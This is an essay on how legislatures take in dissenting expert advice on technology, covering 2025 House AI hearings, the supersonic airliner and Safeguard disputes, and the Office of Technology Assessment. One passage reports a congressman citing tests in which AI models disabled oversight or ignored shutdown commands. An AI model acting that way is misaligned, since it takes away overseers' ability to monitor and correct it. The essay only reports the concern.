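# How legislatures take in dissenting expert advice on emerging technology

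## How expert advice reaches a legislature, and where dissent is lost

Members of legislatures such as the United States Congress, the United Kingdom Parliament and the German Bundestag vote on nuclear power, vaccines, gene editing and artificial intelligence (AI), but few of them have trained in any of these fields. The first chapter of *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You's study of who testifies in Congress, is titled "Members of Congress Are Politicians, Not Experts". Members therefore rely on other people's knowledge. They get much of it in committees, small groups of members that each cover one area of policy, and above all at hearings, where a committee hears and questions witnesses, usually in public. Some legislatures also pay for technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects to guide political decisions.

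Experts often disagree, and a legislature that hears only one side may not know there is another. Dissenting expert advice is technical advice from qualified people that contradicts the government, the developers of a technology, the committee majority or most other experts. The people it contradicts have a large say in who gets to speak, and so in what the legislature learns. Committee chairs control most invitations to testify in Congress, and Ban and colleagues call testimony the product of a committee's "selective search for information". Governments appoint their own scientific advisers, and companies hold the data on their own products and decide which employees will talk about them.

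A dissenter can be wrong. A committee that seats one crank beside one representative of a well-supported view creates false balance, and its members may leave less well informed. A legislature needs a way to hear qualified critics, test their claims and give reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

### Four steps: invited, recorded, answered, used

Expert advice can be lost at any of four steps. First, someone must invite it. Failure here is the hardest to notice, because there is no record of what an uninvited expert would have said. Second, the legislature must record it. Advice given in a private conversation or an unfiled paper is lost once the people who heard or read it forget it. Third, someone with authority must respond to its substance, which doesn't happen when members thank the witness and change the subject. Finally, lawmakers must use it, which they fail to do when they have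 already voted or when they decide on grounds the advice didn't address.

Legislators can use advice without following it. An amended clause, a delay or a rejection with reasons would all count as use. This last step is also the hardest to prove, since members rarely explain which witness, if any, changed their minds.

The second step depends on what "on the record" means. In the strict sense, experts speak on the record when the legislature publishes and keeps their words in a transcript, written evidence or a committee report. A closed briefing may persuade a member better than a public session does, but outsiders cannot check it and later committees cannot look it up. In practice, what counts as on the record varies considerably, as two US House of Representatives hearings on AI, held on consecutive days in June 2025, show.

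### Inside a printed hearing

On 4 June 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI in communications. The majority staff's memo to members, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Communications and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2025), listed four witnesses. They were Chip Pickering, head of INCOMPAS, a trade association of network, energy and technology companies; Ronnie Vasishta of the chip company NVIDIA; Jim Shea of DeepSig, a small firm that makes AI software for wireless networks; and Asad Ramzanali, director of AI and technology policy at a Vanderbilt University centre. Two weeks earlier the House had passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the moratorium became the main dispute at the hearing.

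The published volume, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI in the Everyday* (2025), has five parts that bear on the witnesses' advice.

Each witness first gives a five-minute oral statement. Pickering supported a "pause or temporary moratorium" to give Congress time to write national rules. Ramzanali opposed it, citing the history of railway regulation. He told the members that states had banned unfair freight prices first and Congress had followed with similar national protections, whereas the House now proposed to remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones. He also doubted that building ever larger versions of today's models would give the United States a lasting lead. Most of this disagreement was about policy rather than engineering, which is common at hearings, where the two are hard to separate.

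The prepared statement is the longer text that a witness files in writing. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2025) includes material that did not fit into five minutes of speaking, such as figures on three companies' control of two-thirds of the cloud computing market, an account of what state AI laws require, and more than sixty endnotes. A reader who wants to test his argument has to start with this document. The committee printed the prepared statements as page images, which a text search does not reach, but its Democratic members posted a searchable copy of Ramzanali's on their website. House rules also require witnesses from outside government to attach a curriculum vitae and disclose federal grants and contracts, along with payments from foreign governments (*Truth-in-Testimony Disclosure Form*, 2025). These disclosures help a reader judge a witness's interests, but only after somebody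 has chosen the witness.

Members' questions fill most of the transcript. Each member has five minutes and may question any witness. The chairman, Richard Hudson, put all his questions to Pickering, beginning with a request for examples of how European regulation had held back AI. Near the end, Julie Fedorchak, the Republican then presiding, took up Ramzanali's objection and asked how the moratorium could weaken existing state laws when it applied only to new ones. He answered that its definitions might catch some privacy laws already in force, and that he would have to read the text more closely. Her premise was mistaken. The House text barred states from enforcing AI laws, old or new, as the senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, had said in his opening statement. The hearing closed a moment later with both versions in the transcript and the disagreement unresolved.

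The fourth part consists of documents that members insert into the record. A member asks for unanimous consent, which is granted if no colleague objects. At the end of the hearing, Fedorchak used one sentence to insert all 23 items on the staff list, including a letter from the National Association of Attorneys General and statements against the moratorium from Consumer Reports and the privacy group EPIC. Critics who were not invited to testify can get their views into the official record this way, but members do not have to read what they insert and cannot question its authors.

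The last part consists of answers to written questions. Members had ten business days to send these, and the volume includes replies from all four witnesses. Written replies give experts time to check facts and correct mistakes, and a follow-up letter could clear up a point like Ramzanali's hesitation over the text of the moratorium. Only members ask questions, though, and the procedure does not oblige them to respond to experts.

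### The same week, a thinner record

On 5 June 2025 the House committee that oversees the federal government heard five witnesses on the government's use of AI. *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2025) lists one of them, Bruce Schneier, as a "Minority Witness", meaning that the party without control of the committee had called him. The Democrats had asked Schneier, a computer security specialist who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, to speak about DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, and the risks of feeding government data into AI systems. In *Hearing on the Federal Government and AI*, Schneier (2025) wrote afterwards that the other speakers "mostly talked about how cool AI was".

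Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, told the witnesses that the hearing record would include their full written statements. The printed volume contains only their oral statements and gives a House website for the written ones. It lists the written questions that members sent afterwards, including a set to Schneier, as documents that "may be available upon request". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Shaping Tomorrow*, from a September 2025 AI hearing by a subcommittee of the same committee, does the same. House committees therefore differ in whether they print the written evidence and follow-up questions with the oral statements.

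Outsiders have even less control over what enters the record. In *Data & Society Statement for the Record*, Marwick and Chen (2025) addressed the committee on behalf of a research institute that studies the social effects of automation. Despite its title, the statement is not among the twelve documents in the volume's index, which names the member who submitted each one.

One of the twelve came unexpectedly from a Republican, Scott Perry. He spent his five minutes on tests in which AI models had disabled oversight or ignored shutdown commands, and he inserted into the record a report on the subject by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. "I do not know which one of you to ask," he told the panel, since they all seemed to be in favour of AI. Linda Miller, a former government auditor who runs an anti-fraud company, replied that responsible-use frameworks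 would take such concerns into account. Perry was reasonably dissatisfied with that answer. The committee had invited nobody to speak about loss of control over AI, so its choice of witnesses limited what even a member of the majority could find out.

Schneier testified and his dissent went into the transcript, but legislators sometimes did not respond to it. John McGuire, a Republican, asked each witness whether the United States must have AI dominance. The other four said yes. Schneier said, "No, I do not think it works that way anymore." McGuire thanked him and moved on to praise DOGE. The next day, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform opened its press release, *Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by reporting that expert witnesses had stressed the urgent need to adopt AI responsibly. That is a reasonably fair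 summary of the other four witnesses' testimony, but Schneier had come to warn about harm already under way.

Dissent on the moratorium lost influence mainly because it came late. Energy and Commerce had approved the provision in mid-May, after Democrats failed to strike it. On 21 May, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on AI Regulation*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told a House subcommittee that the moratorium "flies in the face of common sense". The House passed the bill the next morning. By the time Ramzanali spoke, the members in front of him had already voted, and McGuire remarked at the Oversight hearing that "somehow we missed this 10-year ban". The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. State officials and several Republicans had also campaigned against it, so the result cannot reliably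 be credited to any witness.

### What American rules guarantee a minority

Two rules protect disagreement in both chambers of Congress. The first, House Rule XI and Senate Rule XXVI, lets a committee's minority party call its own witnesses for at least one day if a majority of its members on the committee ask the chair before the hearing ends. The Senate exempts its Appropriations Committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's guides to arranging witnesses, the minority usually negotiates with the majority for a place on the panel and can invoke the rule if the talks fail.

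The main limit of this right is that it belongs to a party. It does not help an engineer whose warning embarrasses both sides, or a lone member like Perry whose own leadership does not share his worry. The minority may also choose a good advocate over a good scientist. The majority, meanwhile, does not have to attend the extra day, ask serious questions or wait for the testimony before voting.

The second rule concerns committee reports, in which a committee explains a bill it is sending to the full chamber. A member who gives notice when the committee approves the bill has a few days to file signed minority or additional views, which the committee must include in the report. A court or a later Congress that reads the report will therefore find the dissent alongside the majority's case.

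Only members sign minority views, so an expert's objection gets in only if a member adopts it. The member may trim it to fit a party argument, and the majority need not respond to it. Most importantly for a new technology, members can file minority views only when there is a committee report to attach them to. There is no report when a committee holds hearings on AI for years without approving a bill, or when party leaders bring a bill to the floor that no committee has reported.

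### Standing bodies for technology assessment

Each hearing starts afresh with whichever witnesses the members choose, so several legislatures have set up permanent bodies to study technology for them. An American model was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress until 1995. These bodies usually take one of three forms. In France, members of parliament do the work themselves through OPECST, a joint committee of deputies and senators. The United Kingdom has an office inside Parliament, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), whose staff write briefings for members. Independent institutes, such as the Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands, work at a distance from parliament and often address the public as well. Germany combines the last two forms, since an outside research institute runs the Bundestag's assessment office, TAB. The European Parliamentary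 Technology Assessment network, founded in 1990, links these bodies and lets them compare methods and results. The form largely determines who picks the experts. Elected members do so in France, parliamentary staff in Britain, and researchers outside parliament where an institute does the work.

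## Dissenting scientists on the supersonic airliner and missile defence, 1969 to 1971

In 1969 President Richard Nixon was asking Congress, which had no technology assessment body, to pay for a supersonic airliner and a missile defence system. Many of the scientists who knew these projects best advised the government part-time and in confidence, and much of their advice was unfavourable. Members of Congress learned this in pieces, from a few advisers who agreed to testify and from officials who cited experts and then had to produce them.

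Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974) follows both disputes closely. The two physicists wanted more scientists to challenge the government in public and plainly sided with the dissenters, but they quote hearing transcripts and official letters at length.

### The report Congress could not read

The supersonic transport (SST) was a passenger plane that Boeing was designing with federal money. When President Kennedy launched the project in 1963, he set limits on the plane's weight and noise. By 1969 the planned weight had grown from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, and a heavier plane makes a stronger sonic boom, the shock wave that people on the ground hear as an explosion. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration had exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, at a lower average intensity than the new design would produce, and more than 15,000 people complained.

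On taking office, Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic airliner project, one by a committee of senior officials and the other by a panel of outside experts. Richard Garwin, a physicist on the President's Science Advisory Committee, chaired the outside panel. Its report, dated 30 March 1969 according to Garwin's publication list on the Federation of American Scientists website, recommended that the government end the development contracts and withdraw its support. On 23 September Nixon announced that the project would go ahead.

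Henry Reuss, a Democratic congressman from Wisconsin, secured the release of the officials' review that autumn. One of its panels had concluded that a very high percentage of people would find the booms intolerable. Congress still approved that year's SST money by a wide margin. Senators Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson represented Washington, the home of Boeing. They chaired committees and subcommittees that controlled billions of dollars for other members' projects, and few colleagues wanted to cross them.

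The White House kept the Garwin report secret. When Reuss asked for it, Lee DuBridge, the President's science adviser, replied in April 1970 that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical" of the SST. That was plainly misleading. DuBridge had written in March 1969 that the government should not subsidise the plane. A year later he explained to another congressman, "I am a soldier," and he said he shared the President's faith that industry would solve its problems.

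But DuBridge had mentioned the report in public, so congressional committees knew whom to invite. Garwin testified in 1970, using public sources and leaving out what his panel had told the President. In *Science*, von Hippel and Primack (1972) quote him comparing himself to a lawyer with many clients, who may serve a second client as long as he does not use the first one's confidences.

He told the committees that whenever Boeing missed a requirement in its contract, the FAA had issued an easier one. To help members picture the noise figures, he said that one SST would make as much noise as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. The SST would produce 125 decibels of perceived noise at the airport, against a limit of 108 for new jumbo jets. Every 10 decibels is a tenfold increase in sound energy, so a gap of 17 means a factor of 10^1.7, or about 50.

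Russell Train, who chaired the President's own Council on Environmental Quality, also warned Congress in May 1970 that 500 supersonic aircraft could raise the water content of part of the upper atmosphere by 50 to 100 per cent over a period of years, and might damage the ozone layer. By 1974 Primack and von Hippel were reporting that water vapour was perhaps a smaller problem than Train had feared and nitrogen oxides a larger one. But Train's main point, that nobody yet understood the effects, was right.

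In August 1970 William Magruder, who ran the SST programme, assured a Senate subcommittee that there was no evidence of significant environmental harm and that the government's scientific advisers agreed. The publicly available review that Reuss had extracted contradicted him, but nobody in Congress could check his claim against the Garwin report.

### The votes and the lawsuit

Support for the SST in Congress fell quickly. On 27 May 1970 the House approved its funding by only 176 to 172, and on 3 December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. Congress made its final decision in March 1971, when the House voted 215 to 204 on the 18th to cut off further funds and the Senate followed on the 24th by 51 to 46.

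Meanwhile Gary Soucie, the executive director of Friends of the Earth, and a representative of the Sierra Club had sued for the Garwin report under the Freedom of Information Act. A district judge dismissed the case, ruling that DuBridge's office, the Office of Science and Technology, was part of the President's staff and so outside the Act. A federal appeals court reversed the dismissal on 13 April 1971. In *Soucie v. David*, Chief Judge David Bazelon (1971) reasoned that the office was an agency, and the report an agency record, because the office also evaluated federal science programmes, a duty Congress had originally assigned to the National Science Foundation. The government could withhold advice and recommendations, but it could withhold facts only if they were inseparable from the advice.

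The history Bazelon recounted must have irritated Reuss. When Kennedy set up the office in 1962, a House committee let the plan stand partly because it expected the director to "provide us with more information than we now obtain". The office had now refused Reuss a report on a project he was voting on.

The appeals court sent the case back for the district judge to decide which parts of the report the government could withhold, but the report was released before he had to rule. Edward David, DuBridge's successor, wrote to the plaintiffs' lawyer on 17 August 1971, and the Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971) recorded that the release had ended the dispute. The suit had forced the report out, but by then the report was more than two years old, and Congress had killed the SST five months earlier.

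Judge Malcolm Wilkey, who agreed with the result, thought the lawsuit unnecessary because Garwin had already testified to three committees. Congress could also have called every other member of his panel, as long as it did not ask what they had told the President. Wilkey had a fair point about the engineering, since members did hear the main objections. But they heard them as one physicist's opinion, and could not read that the President's own panel had recommended cancellation. Knowing that might have mattered in a vote as close as 176 to 172.

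Historians differ on how much the experts contributed. Primack and von Hippel think the experts' testimony made the case against the plane conclusive, though they concede that Congress withdrew support mainly because it had other priorities for the money. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, credits a citizens' movement and above all the sonic boom. The 1969 vote partly supports Suisman. Members had damaging official documents that autumn and funded the plane anyway, and they changed sides only after the environmental movement had made the SST an issue in the 1970 elections. Garwin, Train and others then gave wavering members technical grounds for switching.

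### Safeguard and the scientists on each side

The missile defence dispute took place at the same time but ended differently. Safeguard was an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, meant to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. Nixon announced it on 14 March 1969, mainly to protect the silos of the Minuteman missiles that the United States would need to retaliate against a Soviet first strike. It was also supposed to stop a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch. The official purpose of an ABM system had changed repeatedly, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *ABM Rationale Shifting Again* (1971). From 1960 to 1966 it was to protect cities from Soviet missiles, and in 1967 from Chinese ones.

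In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee heard no opponents of missile defence. J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, responded by setting up a special subcommittee under Albert Gore of Tennessee. In March 1969 the subcommittee heard several of the government's former top weapons advisers, including the physicists Hans Bethe and Herbert York and two of President Eisenhower's science advisers, James Killian and George Kistiakowsky. They argued that even Chinese missiles could get through the proposed defence, and that building it might start a new arms race.

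Fulbright then asked the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, to name independent scientists who disagreed. According to Primack and von Hippel, Laird sent eight names, Gore invited four and three testified. Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, and the Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner supported Safeguard as a step towards a much larger system to defend the population, which Nixon had specifically ruled out. Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist, would accept a very limited deployment, but only alongside work on a better system for protecting the silos. Gore told him that his conclusion closely resembled that of Donald Hornig, President Johnson's science adviser, who had just testified against Safeguard.

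The Pentagon had also overstated how much it had consulted scientists. David Packard, the deputy secretary, named Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, as an outside scientist he had talked to. Two days later Panofsky told the subcommittee that they had met by accident at an airport and spoken for about half an hour. He thought the deployment unwise. The Pentagon also listed the President's Science Advisory Committee, which had no chance to comment until three days after Nixon announced his decision.

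On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith to stop spending on Safeguard. Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it, although the tie had already defeated it. Senators then voted 51 to 49 against a milder amendment that would have allowed research but not deployment.

The same pattern returned in 1970, when Nixon wanted more Safeguard sites. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, told the subcommittee that he had asked a group of scientists, most of them opponents, to put politics aside and judge whether the equipment would work. He said their report had found that it would do the job the Defense Department wanted, but he refused to release it. Two members of the group, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to Gore that the report did not support this claim, and Goldberger testified that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", meaning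 senseless from whichever side one looked. The Pentagon released the report on 24 July. It showed that the group believed a more cost-effective defence of Minuteman was possible and had not agreed on whether Safeguard could stop a Chinese attack.

Gore's subcommittee got further than Reuss. It invited critics, recorded their evidence in a transcript and forced officials to answer. But the Senate voted for Safeguard again in August 1970, by 52 to 47. The critics had not persuaded enough senators that missile defence was a bad idea, and its supporters had a serious technical argument too.

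### How many missiles would survive?

George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated that about a quarter of the Minuteman force would survive an attack by the Soviet Union's large SS-9 missiles, even on the Pentagon's more worrying forecasts. He said this was more than enough to retaliate with. Albert Wohlstetter, a University of Chicago strategist who testified for the Safeguard missile defence system, put the figure at about 5 per cent. He accused Rathjens of overstating the strength of the silos, assuming the wrong warheads for the SS-9 and ignoring the attacker's ability to replace missiles that failed.

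A simplified calculation shows how such choices produce the gap. It uses round numbers chosen to give results close to each man's answer, and assumes that 500 SS-9s attack 1,000 silos and that 80 per cent of warheads work.

- **Near Rathjens.** Each missile carries four smaller warheads, so the attacker can aim two at every silo. A working warhead destroys its silo 62.5 per cent of the time. Each shot therefore succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and a silo survives both with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That leaves 250 silos.
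- **Near Wohlstetter.** Each missile carries three larger warheads, 1,500 in all, of which 1,200 work. A working warhead destroys its silo 95 per cent of the time. The attacker can see which missiles have failed and send others in their place, so every silo receives one working warhead and 200 receive two. The survivors number 800 × 0.05 plus 200 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 40.

If the attacker could not replace failures, the same larger warheads would leave about 150 silos rather than 40. Both results depend on the forecast of 500 missiles. In June 1971 the Federation of American Scientists (1971), which campaigned against Safeguard, reported that the Soviet Union had started only 20 new SS-9 silos in 21 months, against a predicted 50 a year. Even counting some newly discovered holes, its large missile force would be about half the predicted size. With 250 missiles, the second calculation leaves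 about 430 silos standing.

Wohlstetter's figure would not have settled the vote either. The United States could also retaliate with bombers and submarines, and even if Minuteman was under threat, Safeguard might not have protected it. Goldberger argued that if the Soviet Union built enough accurate missiles to endanger the silos, Safeguard would be irrelevant.

### A professional society as referee

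Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, the professional body for analysts who study military and industrial decisions mathematically, to examine the conduct of Rathjens and two allies, the physicist Steven Weinberg and Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner. The three declined to take part. In 1971 a committee of the society published a report that largely accepted Wohlstetter's criticisms and condemned the three men's analysis as below professional standards.

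This kind of check has some merit. Few senators could tell whether a witness had used the wrong figure for silo strength, so someone competent ought to review the testimony. Von Hippel and Primack admit that some scientists in these debates were biased or careless, though they think such cases were rare.

But their objections to this particular referee are stronger. They complain that the committee examined one narrow technical issue and used it to condemn the ABM critics broadly. It also attached guidelines urging analysts to be loyal to their employers in almost all circumstances, which would count against any adviser who contradicted the Pentagon. Many of the society's members worked for the armed services or their contractors. The committee also judged only one side. Foster had given the Senate a false description of a secret report, which was at least as serious as a disputed figure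 for silo strength, and no professional body investigated him. One party called the committee in against the other two years after the vote, so it could do little for legislators.

### What members of Congress concluded

Members of Congress had worried about their dependence on the executive well before Safeguard. In 1963 George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, complained that "we have to take a great deal on faith". That same year Senator Edward Bartlett, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, objected that committees relied for expert advice on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. The disputes over the airliner and Safeguard strengthened these complaints. Kunkle's *New Challenge or the Past Revisited* (1995), a history of the OTA's origins, gives more weight to the wish for advice independent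 of the executive than to concern about technology's side effects. Congress had researchers in the Library of Congress, but their study of the airliner, the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *The Supersonic Transport*, is dated 15 April 1971, three weeks after the Senate had ended the project.

Von Hippel and Primack credit the Federation of American Scientists with helping to establish open hearings, with witnesses on both sides, in the Armed Services committees, which had previously heard only supporters.

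Congress also set rules for committees that advise the executive. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Nixon signed on 6 October 1972, requires them to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". They must announce their meetings, generally open them to the public and let outsiders file statements. Their papers are also public, subject to the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. When a presidential committee publishes a report, the President has a year to tell Congress what he will do about its recommendations or why he will not act.

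The last rule is unusual in creating a legal duty to answer expert advice. But it applies only to public reports, so a President who kept a panel's findings confidential, as Nixon had with those of Garwin's panel, would not have to reply to Congress. The Act also did not help members judge the technical claims in the papers they obtained. They wanted their own experts for that, and a week later Nixon signed the law that created the OTA.

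## How the Office of Technology Assessment worked, 1972 to 1995

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small agency of scientists, engineers and other specialists who worked only for Congress. It opened early in 1974 and produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Disputes over the supersonic airliner and missile defence had shown members how little they could find out when the President's advisers kept quiet. The OTA gave them their own researchers to question the government, and it gave outside critics a new way to reach Congress. But the OTA's staff wrote the reports and decided what to do with critics' objections.

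### Who controlled the office

The bill that came to the House floor in February 1972 gave the office an eleven-member governing board with only four members of Congress. The President would have appointed four others from the public. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, warned that the President could also count on the director and the two agency heads on the board, giving him a seven-to-four majority. Kunkle recounts that the House accepted Brooks's amendment to fill the board with members of Congress, then passed the bill 256 to 118.

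Negotiators for the two chambers settled on a board of six senators and six representatives, with the seats split equally between the parties. The director was a nonvoting member, and the chair alternated between the Senate and the House every two years. Neither party could approve a study if all the other party's members voted against it, whereas on most committees the majority party has enough seats to act alone.

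The act also created an advisory council of ten eminent outsiders, who sat with the heads of the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Some early supporters hoped they would watch for dangerous technologies and propose studies of them, but the board soon ended that hope. The board's first chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, wanted a study of generic drugs because manufacturers and government experts had contradicted each other about them before his subcommittee. The council was not due to meet for another month, but Senator Ernest Hollings called it "ridiculous" to wait, and the board went ahead. Harold Brown, the council's chairman, resigned in 1975. Kunkle attributes his resignation to the way the board had sidelined the council.

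Under the act, a committee chair could request a full assessment, the board could order one, or the director could start one after consulting the board. A chair could also pass on a request from the committee's senior minority member or from a majority of the committee. Neither an engineer with a warning nor a member whose chair refused to help could start a full assessment. By 1984, however, the OTA let individual members request smaller products, such as briefings and background papers, without the board's approval.

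The law required executive agencies to give the office the information it asked for, and its board could issue subpoenas. The Congressional Research Service puts the office's budget at $2 million in fiscal year 1974 and $21.3 million in 1995, its highest before adjusting for inflation. For most of the office's last decade, Congress capped its staff at 143, but about 200 people worked there, including temporary researchers.

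### One study from request to release

The fullest outside account of the procedure is by a critic, Warner (1984). His *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, lists fifteen stages in a study. A typical assessment took one to two years, cost about $500,000 and ran to 200 or 300 pages. The office's own description, *The Assessment Process*, gives the same main steps.

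Staff first asked the committee's aides what they needed. The staff checked that the office had the resources and could say something useful, and that interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. An internal screening committee considered who had a stake in the question and who might sit on an advisory panel. The director then took a proposal to the board. Board meetings averaged less than an hour, and the board usually approved proposals by acclamation because the staff had already settled any disagreements with board members' aides.

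Next the OTA recruited the panel, typically 12 to 20 people from universities, companies, unions and consumer groups. It looked for people who disagreed with one another. The panel met two or three times, suggested other ways to approach the problem and criticised drafts. Meanwhile a small project team did the research, hired contractors to analyse data or write case studies, and sometimes held a workshop on a single difficult point. As many as 75 to 100 outside reviewers might then comment on a draft, including government agencies, interested companies and independent experts.

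The project team decided which criticisms to accept. It sent the final draft to the director with a memo that set out the reviewers' main criticisms and the OTA's response to each. If the director approved, the draft and the memo went to the board, which normally took about two weeks to authorise release. The OTA gave the report to the committee that had asked for it, sent a summary to every member of Congress and then published the report.

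An expert who disagreed with a draft could object in a panel meeting, at a workshop or in a written review. The team changed the text if it accepted the objection. If it rejected a serious objection, it recorded the objection and its reasons in the memo. This was a better answer than most witnesses get at a hearing, but the memo went to the director and the board, not to Congress as a whole. The published report might include the expert's position among several others, usually credited to unnamed "critics" or "skeptics".

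Panel members had no right to print a dissent. The OTA took sole responsibility for its conclusions and did not try to bring a panel to agreement, and its reports carried a note that serving on the panel did not imply endorsement. Because members did not have to sign the report, they did not have to water down their opinions to agree on a text. They could also criticise the result in a newspaper or at a hearing. But a reader could not tell from the report how many panel members had disagreed with a conclusion.

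Warner proposed that the OTA print additional or dissenting comments from panel members, and that a panel be able to veto all or part of a report it judged biased or inaccurate. The veto would have been a mistake, because panels included people with money at stake. Printing the dissents would have added only a few pages. Graves (2018) argues in *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* that the panels and the evenly divided board made it hard for an industry or a party to capture the office, since so many people had a chance to object. He is probably right, but the staff who wrote the draft also judged the objections.

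The OTA set out options and the likely effects of each in its reports, and left the choice to members of Congress. During the 1972 debate, Marvin Esch, a Republican supporter of the bill, had promised the House that the office was "not intended to make recommendations".

### The crisis of 1977

The OTA was slow to win Congress's trust. In 1977, when Kennedy was again chairing the board, a *New York Times* columnist accused him of taking over the agency. Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican, resigned from the board with the same complaint, while critics on the left called the office a rubber stamp for the White House. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), board members had their own aides working inside the OTA, and appropriators cut its budget. The first director, the former congressman Emilio Daddario, left in 1977. In his resignation letter,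 quoted in the OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977*, he wrote that he had always planned to leave after the first phase of the office's development.

Daddario's successor, Russell Peterson, a former governor of Delaware and an active environmentalist, tried to make the office more independent. He drew up his own list of subjects for the OTA to study, in the spirit of the early-warning service Daddario had first imagined. His congressional overseers disliked this, and he lasted little more than a year.

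John Gibbons, a physicist from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, took over in 1979. The politicians on the board stopped involving themselves in hiring and in choosing advisory panels. Gibbons largely gave up Peterson's ambition to set the agenda. He ended the cost overruns, surveyed committees every year about what they needed and kept the office out of party fights. These changes made the panels more credible, but committee chairs now had even more influence over which subjects the panels discussed.

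### Ashton Carter's paper on "Star Wars"

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for research to eventually remove the threat of nuclear missiles. This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed "Star Wars". The OTA expected Congress to ask about the programme and commissioned a study from Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had once worked at the OTA and later became Secretary of Defense. When Carter was about halfway through, two members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Republican Larry Pressler and the Democrat Paul Tsongas, asked the OTA to publish his findings in time for a hearing.

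Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, examined lasers, particle beams and other weapons that might destroy Soviet missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning. One hit during this phase can destroy a missile before it releases its warheads, of which the American MX could carry up to ten. But the boost phase is short, and the attacker can make it shorter. The MX burned for about three minutes and reached an altitude of 200 kilometres. Studies for the Defense Department had shown that engineers could build a missile of about the same size that finished burning in less than a minute, at 80 to 90 kilometres, if it carried 25 per cent less. Its entire boost phase would then take place inside the atmosphere, which some beams cannot penetrate.

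The Soviet Union could also attack the defensive satellites, build more missiles or turn to bombers and cruise missiles, which the proposed weapons would not stop. Nobody had yet built a weapon that met the required specifications, even in a laboratory. Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was so unlikely that neither the government nor the public should count on one, and he described this as the apparent consensus among informed members of the defence technical community. He left open whether a limited defence, for example of missile silos, would be worth having.

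The paper had bypassed much of the OTA's usual procedure. Background papers did not need the board's approval, and this one cost $29,700, $300 below the sum at which the director had to ask the board for money. Board members received it on 23 April 1984, Pressler released it on the 24th, and Gibbons read long passages from it to the Foreign Relations Committee on the 25th. The OTA had explained in the preface that a background paper was not a full assessment. Journalists and politicians took it for the OTA's official verdict anyway, an understandable mistake after Gibbons's testimony.

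On 4 June, William Taft, the deputy secretary of defense, asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper, which the Pentagon thought contained "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". SDI's technical team and scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory wrote detailed criticisms. The physicists Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz also criticized the paper in detail in a letter to a senator.

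Gibbons asked three experts to read the paper and the Pentagon's objections. They were Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former Pentagon research chief. All three praised the paper and advised him not to withdraw it, and he refused the Pentagon's request.

Warner objected that none of the three was sympathetic to strategic defence. He was right to question their independence. Townes had publicly opposed Reagan's plan, Carter had thanked Kent by name in the paper, and Perry went on to chair the OTA's advisory council. They also gave their verdicts by telephone, so outsiders had little to check. Publishing the Pentagon's criticisms with a point-by-point reply would have been a stronger answer. Warner made a similar proposal, that the OTA print an agency's comments as an appendix whenever it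 relied on that agency's information, as the GAO already did.

The accusation that Carter had revealed secrets was more dangerous to the OTA. He and his OTA manager had shown a draft to an Army official, who told them on 10 April that it contained sensitive material belonging to other offices. They published without seeking formal clearance. Carter maintained that the important physics was well known and that he could treat the subject fully without classified details. Pentagon investigators found that nobody in the department was "deliberately culpable", and the FBI declined to investigate unless the board or an affected agency asked it to. Senator Orrin Hatch, a board member, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to look into the matter. Kunkle judges that the charges did not hold up.

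Carter was in a far better position than Richard Garwin had been in 1970. Garwin had to testify from public sources while the White House kept his panel's report secret. Carter had full access to classified studies, published his conclusion through Congress and kept it in print against the Pentagon's wishes. The scientists who disagreed with Carter were worse off. They could write letters and publish rebuttals elsewhere, but the OTA had not included their objections in the paper that senators were reading.

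### The missile defence reports of 1985 and 1988

On 22 March 1984, a month before Carter's paper came out, the board ordered a full assessment of missile defence. At that meeting Senator Ted Stevens, the board's Republican vice-chairman, worried that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the OTA by taking on such partisan subjects.

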